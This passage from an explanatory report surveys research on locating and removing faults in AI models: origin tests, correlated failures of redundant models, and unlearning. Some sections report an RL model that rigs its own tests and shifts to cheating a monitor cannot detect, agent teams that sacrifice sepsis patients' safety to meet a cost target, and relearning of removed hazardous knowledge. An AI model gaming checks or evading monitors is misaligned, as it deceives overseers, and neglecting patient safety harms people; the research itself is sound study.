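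A wrong result from a test of whether two models are related could lead a company to discard a sound model or accuse the wrong supplier. *Stemma* (2026) therefore compares these tests partly by how many related pairs they find when they wrongly flag only 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Its test set has 98 related pairs, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, and 672 unrelated pairs, including some models with very similar designs.

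An error rate of 1 percent means about seven false matches among the 672 unrelated pairs. That may be acceptable for a company checking one suspected model, but a company that compared its product with 1,000 unrelated public models would get about ten false matches at the same rate, and might still miss the true ancestor. These tests are therefore better for checking a particular suspicion than for an open search. If a supplier runs the model behind an interface, the investigator also has to know that the supplier did not change the version between queries.

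Even a correct match shows only which ancestor a model came from. The fault may have come from the fine-tuning, or the fine-tuning may have removed the ancestor's fault, as it did with some of the biases that Wang and Russakovsky studied. An investigator can also check whether the ancestor and its other descendants fail on the same inputs. If they do, the ancestor is a much more likely source of the fault, though shared training data could also explain the pattern.

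### Connected and blended parts compared

| Method | What the investigator needs | What the method can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing connected components | Readable outputs between components and a corrected version of each | That a repair works, though joint faults require testing combinations |
| Reading the record of an agent's run | A record of inputs and outputs | The step that experts would name, in about half of short runs and a third of long ones |
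| Rerunning an agent from a changed step | A way to restore the earlier state | That a correction works, if the control runs fail |
| Training-data attribution | The weights and the training examples | A ranking of suspect examples, which retraining can confirm |
| Testing a model's origin | Queries to the model and to each suspected ancestor | A probable family relation, but not the source of the fault |

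An investigator can check whether a connected part caused a failure by changing that part and running the system again. If the parts are blended, the same test requires a new training run, which usually only the supplier can do. This supports the claim that modularity makes faults easier to locate, though in the agent experiments even the best models often named the wrong step when the messages were readable.

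Real failures may be even harder to trace. In most of the agent tests, the investigator starts with a run already known to have failed, and the run usually has a labelled cause. In the hospital example, nobody would give the sepsis company a list of failed cases, and the company could replace every component of its product without removing the failure.

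## Experiments on whether redundant models fail together

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how often separately developed versions fail together, but they had to assume how much difficulty varies between inputs. Researchers can measure joint failures directly by running several versions on the same inputs and counting how often more than one fails.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

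Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or got any of its 241 yes-or-no results wrong.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

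Voting still prevented most failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of 700 per million inputs for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three, a reduction of about 94 percent. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed only about 1.5 times per million inputs, so the actual rate was roughly 25 times as high.

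Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA-led experiment in which 20 programs also failed together, even though they were written under a process much closer to the critics' own. The dependence seems to have been weaker there. Groups of three failed about 200 times per million, compared with roughly 110 for independent programs with the same average failure rate.

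Some programs failed together because the same unusual input triggered different mistakes in unrelated parts of their code. An engineer who compared two programs line by line, looking for a common fault, could miss this.

One critic also objected that a vote returns a wrong answer only if most of the programs make the *same* error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which returns no answer has failed too. Their reply is fair for an interceptor, which has to act. But the distinction matters for detecting faults, because comparing two wrong answers reveals an error only if they differ.

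### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests. The programs ran without the language models, so the experiment tests software written by AI, not models making predictions.

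On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 115.36 such cases.

Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they don't. Ron and colleagues found this mistake in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

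They then tested every possible group of three programs under majority voting.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Number with no failures | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Failures of the worst one | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that such voting is useful with coding agents. Although 11,844 groups were faultless, more than half of the single programs were faultless without voting. One bad program, which caused over half of all the failures, also accounts for much of the fall in the average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the average for groups of three.

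Voting protected well against that one program. It failed on about 1 percent of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random tests, so a buyer could easily accept it. But voting did little against the shared geometrical mistake. Groups that failed on any inputs failed on about 416 on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that one fault caused nearly all of these failures. Every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests was faultless. Choosing the best supplier would have worked better than voting among randomly chosen ones, although nobody could have known in advance which supplier that was.

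Results from a single task may not generalize to others. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems. They left out problems that earlier models had found very easy or very hard, because shared failure is difficult to measure when nearly all programs succeed or nearly all fail. On ordinary test inputs, about 66 percent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was about 72 percent.

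They also measured the gain in reliability from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. Suppose single programs solve 80 percent of problems, and voting would raise this to 90 percent if failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 84 percent, the fraction is 0.4. The measured fraction was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

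### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Researchers can compare language models' wrong answers even when there is no program to inspect for mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

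| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures measure how often comparing two models would fail to reveal a shared failure, not how often shared failures occur. On HELM, an operator who compared two typical models would see them disagree in only about 40 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

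More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' statistical estimates for HELM imply that, when both are wrong, two models of average accuracy choose the same answer about 60 percent of the time, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74 percent of the time. Although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, comparing two of them is less likely to reveal the mistakes that remain.

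The same problem affects the common practice of using one model to grade another's work. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It often overrated models from its own company even more.

Some of the agreement may come from an undisclosed common origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An operator who used them as independent checks would have gained almost nothing.

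Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports similar findings for forecasts. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

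But this measure gives high correlations even for forecasters who have nothing in common. Two people who know nothing about the events might make unrelated guesses that scatter around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, both people will usually be too low on those and too high on the rest, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from a different study. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. This is a better sign of a shared fault, and averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

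### How much agreement to expect from independent models

Kim and colleagues' comparison with random choice has a related weakness, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose them 75, 15 and 10 percent of the time. Two models that err independently will then choose the same one about 60 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 0.60), which is the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

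In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much of the agreement this kind of effect could explain. "Monoculture" here means that models behave too much alike. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. The researchers used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, then uses these to predict how often the model will be right. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a difficult item. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially on both leaderboards and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

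This does not prove that the models err independently, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a flaw, the questions it affects will look difficult, and the method will attribute the shared failures to that difficulty.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they analysed 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees), the errors looked almost unrelated. The correlation appeared only when they added other types of model, which got some of the supposedly difficult cases right. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

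They conclude that the HELM data cannot settle whether those models share flaws. The Hugging Face data are more informative because they include many openly published models from a wider range of developers. Those models fell into two clusters that did not match differences in overall accuracy or subject strengths, but corresponded more closely to developer and model family. Some of the shared failure on that leaderboard therefore probably comes from shared origins.

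An operator deciding whether to compare two models can still use Kim and colleagues' figures, because comparison misses matching wrong answers whatever their cause. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. Replacing one model with an unrelated one should help if the two fail together because they share an origin, but if every model fails because the question is misleading, the operator needs a different kind of check, such as a person or a measurement.

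Question difficulty might also explain why accurate models agree more on their errors, because the few questions they miss may be mainly those with a very tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since accurate models would agree on the true answer and the leaderboard would count it as an error.

### Agents that check less when they work in a team

Redundant checks can fail for another reason, unrelated to hard inputs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer.

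The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because the task was set up so that catching fewer cases saved money. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when teams of agents wrote the programs than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

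Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed less often that it would harm patients, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. The gap between single agents and teams averaged 24 points across the five models, and fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted statistically for these three behaviours. This fits their explanation that each agent left the safety of the whole system to others, but it is not conclusive. The model that classified the agents' behaviour also had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its classifications. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams let through more misinformation than single agents did, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

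Srinivasan and colleagues also tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

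A single agent using the same model often found the problem, so the teams failed because of how they divided the work, not because the model was unable to find it. The study covers only Claude models, and other models may behave differently in teams.

### Which differences reduce shared failure

Nogueira and colleagues compared three ways of making programs differ: using different models, different programming languages, or different prompts (the instructions given to the model). The table shows how much of the possible gain groups of three programs achieved by voting.

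| What the researchers varied | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt hardly helped, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. But mixed-model groups were no more reliable, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.92 for single-model groups. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, and so made up more of the single-model groups. A mixture of models gains more from voting, but it can still do worse than one good model if it includes weak ones.

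How often programs fail together also depends on which models wrote them. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed together only slightly more often than chance would predict, whereas the failures of those by Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 overlapped much more. In general, the stronger models had more distinctive failures. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models, but the two studies measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted programs as failing together if they failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed.

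Buying a second model from a different company may reduce shared failures less than it appears to. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer only 2 percentage points less often on HELM, and 7 points less often on Hugging Face, than two otherwise similar models from one company. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, when both programs in a pair had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of pairs from the same agent system and 55 percent of pairs from different systems. A second company can still keep a service running when the first has an outage, because outages have little to do with how the models learned.

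Using models with different internal designs can help, depending on the task. In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida combined image classifiers of different designs, including a transformer, the design behind most language models. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes instead of ten. The last column below gives the rate expected if the three models' errors were independent, calculated from their separate error rates.

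| Image collection | Best single model wrong | Best group of three wrong | Group of three if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 6.3% | 4.1% |

Adding two models to the best one brought no benefit on the easier collection but removed about a quarter of the errors on the harder collection. All three models were pretrained on versions of ImageNet, which may explain some of the errors they still shared.

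Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also found that design affects whether image models make related errors. Two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in a picture, made closely related errors, but their errors had little relation to those of models built in other ways. When the researchers fine-tuned several companies' language models to judge the tone of financial news, correlations between the models' errors were more widespread. They attribute this to the models' similar design, but the experiment cannot distinguish that from the effect of overlapping pretraining data. They trained the image models on only 2,000 pictures each and did not try to make them accurate, so the exact correlations may not apply to commercial models.

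A cheaper way to obtain several models is to train the same one repeatedly on the same data with different random choices. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically when this can work. When a model fails on an input because of an unlucky random choice during training, another run may well succeed, but every run is likely to fail if the data contain nothing relevant to the input.

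Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that a model can recognise only if it has seen an example of a member. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from that group, and every model trained on such a dataset may make the same mistake. With 3,000 people the chance falls to 5 percent, and with 5,000 to less than 1 percent. The hospital in the earlier example faces a similar risk if it buys a second speech-to-text product to check the first. If both suppliers trained on recordings with hardly any speakers of a certain accent, both products may mishear the same medical terms. Recordings of those speakers would help more than a third product trained on the same data.

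## Experiments on removing a faulty contribution

An engineer who has traced a fault to one dataset still has to remove what the model learned from it. The surest repair is to retrain the model without the bad data, but retraining a large model after every fault costs too much. Researchers have therefore tried to build models from which a developer can later remove a contribution, and to remove contributions from ordinary models by altering their weights after training. They judge both methods against the model that full retraining would have produced.

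### Separate models for separate shares of the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. They were thinking of privacy laws that let people withdraw their data, but the method works the same way for faulty data. It has four steps:

1. Divide the training records at random into equal groups, called shards. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
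2. Divide each shard into slices. Train the shard's model on the first slice and save a copy of its weights (a checkpoint). Then train it on the first two slices together and save it again, and so on until it has learned from the whole shard.
3. To answer a query, run all the models and take the majority answer, or average their confidence in each possible answer.
4. To remove a record, go back to the last checkpoint saved before the record's slice came in, delete the record, and repeat the training from there. The other models stay as they are.

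Levine and Feizi's voting models divide their data in a similar way, though their aim is to resist tampering.

If a shard has four slices, the four stages of training use one, two, three and four slices of data, or ten in all. If the bad record is in the third slice, the developer repeats only the last two stages, which is 70 percent of the work. The average over the four possible slices is 75 percent of the work. With more slices this average falls towards two thirds, so slicing can make the removal of a single record at most 1.5 times as fast on average. In the tests, slicing did not reduce accuracy as long as total training time stayed the same, but the developer has to store all the checkpoints.

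Sharding can save much more, depending on where the bad records are. Suppose there are 20 equal shards and 20 bad records scattered at random. The probability that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. On average, the developer therefore has to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 12.8, of the 20 models. With 60 bad records the average rises to 19.1, so nearly every model needs retraining. If all 20 bad records come from one supplier, and the developer has kept that supplier's data in one shard, only one model needs retraining.

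Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The third column below is calculated from the formula above, and the speed-up is relative to retraining a single model on all the remaining data.

| Data | Records removed | Shards touched, on average | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 classes) | 4 | 3.7 | 8.01× | 16.7 points |
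| Purchase (shopping records, 2 classes) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points (correct class among the top five) |

The speed-up depends on how many shards contain the removed records. The loss of accuracy depends more on how much data each model has for each class. A Purchase shard holds about 6,000 records per class, while an ImageNet shard holds only about 64 photographs per class. Averaging the models' confidence instead of counting votes reduced the average loss of top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 16.1 to 11.8 percentage points.

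Starting every model from the same pretrained weights helped more. With ImageNet weights and CIFAR-100 split into ten shards, the accuracy loss was about 4 points, or less than 1 point when any of the top five answers counted as correct. But as with voters that share pretrained weights, retraining on the shards cannot remove a fault that came from ImageNet.

Keeping each supplier's data together has drawbacks too. If one hospital supplies nearly all the examples of a rare disease, only one model in 20 learns to recognise the disease, and the others outvote that model. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data of people most likely to withdraw it, but warn that this could make predictions less fair. Grouping by supplier also doesn't help when a fault affects data from many suppliers, such as when a labelling program malfunctions for a month.

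SISA's guarantee is unusually strong, because the repaired model is one that could have come from training without the deleted records. But *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) reports that the guarantee covers only deletion requests that do not depend on the model, and engineers tracing a fault choose what to delete based on how the model behaved. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by selecting the shards independently of one another. This extension probably matters more for a legal promise of deletion than for a repair, which only needs to remove the fault.

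### Splitting a network into modules

SISA has to be planned before training begins, but in 2020 Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan proposed a way to split an already trained network into modules, one for each class it can recognise. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, the module for "3" keeps the parts of the network that help it tell a 3 from other digits. The ten modules together do the original network's job, and a developer can replace a poor module for "3" with one from another network. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) extends the method to convolutional networks, and later work applies it to networks that process sequences.

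Modules of this kind help correct a fault that affects one class, but they do not separate one supplier's contribution from another's. A dataset with bad labels may have changed how the network responds to edges and curves, and every module cut from that network inherits the change. Replacing the module for "3" would leave the same fault in the other nine modules.

Modules can also form during training. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) trains an image classifier, rewarding it for sending each image through only a few modules while using all of them about equally overall. The modules then compete for images and specialise. Since the developer does not choose what each module learns, what the classifier learns from one supplier's data could still be spread over several modules.

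### Leaving out one owner's data

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is built with a separate module for each data owner. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public web text. For each private collection, they then copied some of that model's blocks and trained the copies on that collection to make an expert. Each expert trained alongside the public model, whose weights were frozen, and so learned to work with that model without any contact with other experts. In the finished model, a router compares each piece of text with a numerical profile of every expert and uses the best matches. The operator can remove an owner's contribution by deleting that owner's expert and profile, without retraining the model.

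Shi and colleagues used seven collections as stand-ins for private data, including news, computer code and academic papers. Adding all seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. Removing an owner's data takes away only what the model could not also learn from the rest, so the model could still write news. The public model scored 76.0 on the news task without any news collection, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

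Keeping the collections apart reduced accuracy somewhat. A smaller version, with three experts and the public model, averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks. A similar model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5, but used about twice the computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, it averaged only 46.3.

FlexOlmo also needs more computation and storage. One version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per input as an ordinary 7-billion-weight model. The version with all seven private collections has 37 billion weights to store.

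For their best scores, Shi and colleagues added an optional step, tuning the router on public documents that resembled the private collections. This makes the separation slightly less strict, because a private collection can then have a small influence on the profiles of other experts, and that influence would remain after its own expert was removed. Without the tuning, the average score fell only from 52.4 to 51.3, so an owner who wants complete removal can skip this step with little loss in performance.

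### Directing data into chosen weights

A developer can also reserve a small part of a single network for data that may need to be removed later. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which contains a correction for every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these corrections so that chosen examples mainly change chosen weights. After training, the developer deletes those weights or sets them to zero.

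For example, suppose a model's answer to one question is the sum of a core weight and a removable weight, both starting at zero. Training on a bad dataset moves the answer to 10. In ordinary training, each weight might rise to 5, and deleting the removable one would leave half the fault. With routing, the removable weight rises to 10 and the core weight stays at zero.

Suppose the model is then trained on another example of the same fault, which nobody has labelled as bad. Its answer is already 10, so there is no error to correct and the core weight still does not change. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It helps with repairs because a developer may not have to find every bad example.

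Their first language-model experiments worked, but considerably damaged the model's general performance. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small region and then deleted it. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short round of further training repaired most of the general damage. They then retrained the model on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on biology texts and 0.03 above it on web text.

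Later versions did less harm. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and directed what it learned from the biology articles into about 2 or 3 percent of the units in each layer. Zeroing those units' weights removed more biology than leaving the biology articles out of the training data did, probably because the units had also absorbed some of the biology in articles on medicine and chemistry. The model also lost a little general knowledge, equivalent to about 5 percent less training.

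To test whether the knowledge of biology had really been removed, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on biology articles until it predicted them as well as an ordinary model did. This took 350 steps, the same number as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. It took only 50 steps for an ordinary model after a standard unlearning method had been used to remove biology.

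Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model performed close to one trained without that subject. Training five separate models, each on a different selection of subjects, would have taken five runs instead of one. This result held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, although they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

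Roland and colleagues measure performance by how much ordinary training would give the same prediction error. In a test on children's stories, their model scored 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep and 0.61 on one it was supposed to lose. A model trained without that topic still scored 0.65 on it, because stories on different topics share most of their language. The score on a removed topic therefore does not fall to zero, and developers need to compare it with the score of a model trained without the topic to tell whether the removal worked.

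They also tried a simpler design, in which they trained a model on general data only and then added an adapter for each subject. It did about as well as their own modules when one adapter was active, but generally got worse when several were. Their own modules could be combined without this loss.

Absorption had the clearest advantage when labels were missing. With half of the training data unlabelled, the score on subjects meant to be removed from the model was 0.60 with routed modules and 0.85 with filtering or adapters. Shilov and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model's Spanish ability matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

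Routing can remove behaviour as well as knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code and a test for it. The model could cheat in three ways, and a monitor detected only one of them, writing a test that always passes. When they penalised the cheating the monitor detected, the model switched to another method and cheated on about 26 percent of puzzles.

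They then left the reward unchanged and routed the training updates from detected cheating into a removable adapter. The model cheated on up to 38 percent of puzzles with the adapter in place. Removing it almost eliminated cheating of all kinds, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Removing an adapter trained without routing left cheating at about 22 percent, so the routing itself made a difference.

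Alex Cloud took part in all four of these studies, so they are not fully independent. A different group, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), reports a related success with much smaller units of data in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 1 billion weights so that any one of about 6 million Wikipedia articles could be removed. Each layer has 500 units that are used for every article and a pool of 8,000 more. Each article also uses a fixed set of 100 units from the pool, determined by its title. Facts found in a single article tend to be stored in that article's pool units, because few other articles change those units, while facts repeated across articles tend to be stored in the 500 shared units.

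Switching off an article's units sharply reduced recall of facts found only in that article but did not affect recall of related facts. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. The modular model did as well as an ordinary one on standard language tests.

This method has two practical limits. Switching units off leaves the information in the file, so somebody with the weights could switch the units on again. Zeroing the units is permanent, but it also affects other articles that share them. Zeroing the units of 100 randomly chosen articles would disable about 72 percent of the pool and most of what other articles had stored there.

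### Faults in the shared base

In all the methods that train removable parts around a common core, removing a part does not fix a fault in the core. If FlexOlmo's public training text contains a backdoor, an operator can delete all seven experts and still have the backdoor. Likewise, removing Ward and colleagues' adapters would not fix a fault in the frozen model beneath them. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, a false claim repeated in many Wikipedia articles would count as shared knowledge, and removing one of the articles would leave the claim in the model.

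Replacing the base is also harder than replacing a part. FlexOlmo's experts were trained to work with one particular public model, and what they learned depends on that model, as in the earlier example of a single weight. If Ai2 had to correct the public model, the owners would probably have to retrain their experts.

The shared base also limits the accuracy lost to modularity. SISA without pretrained weights shares nothing between its models, and it lost 19 points on ImageNet. Shilov and colleagues' system shares nearly the whole network, and it lost the equivalent of 5 percent of training. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but SISA's results also improved greatly once its models shared pretrained weights. Developers can usually make a modular system more accurate by moving more knowledge into the base, but they can then no longer remove that knowledge separately.

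They also have to assign data to parts before training, when they don't yet know which data are faulty. Putting data from every doubtful supplier in a removable part is sensible, but it doesn't protect against a fault in data that everyone trusted. Removable parts also may not stay separate after further training. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the later training that turns a language model into an assistant would mix their modules' contents with the core.

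### Unlearning in ordinary models

Most existing models were not built with removable parts, so researchers have devised machine unlearning methods, which usually train the finished model a little more. One simple method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Another, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes unwanted material. Developers usually train on other data at the same time to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

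The best methods now work very well when judged by a model's answers. *BLADE* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 3 billion weights had to forget some facts about invented authors while still answering other questions properly. Its method scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting, accuracy and answer quality. The next best method scored 0.828, and the rest scored between 0.22 and 0.64.

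Training the model again can weaken the unlearning. One pass over the forgotten material worsened the results for both *BLADE* and the next best method. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports larger tests, in which the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 was supposed to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Modest retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 points after a variant of it. Some other versions of the model recovered little because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities, which made them seem to resist retraining.

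Ghosal and colleagues saw an even faster reversal. They used a conventional method to make an ordinary model forget the Harry Potter books, and fewer than ten steps of retraining undid the forgetting. Their own model, which kept the books in separate units, resisted the same retraining.

These tests retrain the model on the material it was supposed to forget, as an attacker might. A company repairing an accidental fault faces no attacker, so the tests may exaggerate its risk. But forgotten knowledge can also return by accident. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brought it back, and Ghosal and colleagues cite a case in which quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, did the same. Downstream companies routinely do both. A supplier could therefore test a repaired model and find the fault gone, but a customer's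 ordinary fine-tuning could then bring the fault back.

Knowledge removed with newer methods is harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that had forgotten equally much, because a model that forgets less at first also has less to regain. Retraining consistently recovered less knowledge with its method than with the others. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower recovery than with several older methods, though still faster than in a model retrained without the data. A survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that most current methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

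Unlearning can also remove too much. When Ghosal and colleagues used two conventional methods to remove single Wikipedia articles, the model lost facts from related articles at about the same rate as facts from the target article. The damage depends partly on how the model stores knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. With all three methods tested, removing the target did less harm to other knowledge in models whose internal features overlapped less. Developers may therefore be able to make later repairs easier by reducing this overlap, without building separate modules.

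### Finding a fact and changing it

If the damage comes from changing the wrong weights, finding where a model stores the unwanted information should help. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. The researchers located each fact with a method called causal tracing. For example, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001. The researchers then rerun the noisy sentence with the original internal activity copied in at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to 0.5, those layers have restored about 54 percent of what the noise removed, which suggests that they carry much of the information.

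Next they used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a different, false answer. ROME changes the weights in one layer, so they could apply it at different layers and see where it worked best. Edits did not work best in the layers that tracing had picked out for each fact, although they should have if location mattered. At the layer that ROME normally uses, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing results (correlation −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship.

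The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Editing at ROME's usual layer achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, and editing at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96 percent.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. In the variant designed to resemble causal tracing most closely, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. Developers can therefore make this kind of repair without knowing where the model stores the fact, and causal tracing results don't help them choose a layer.

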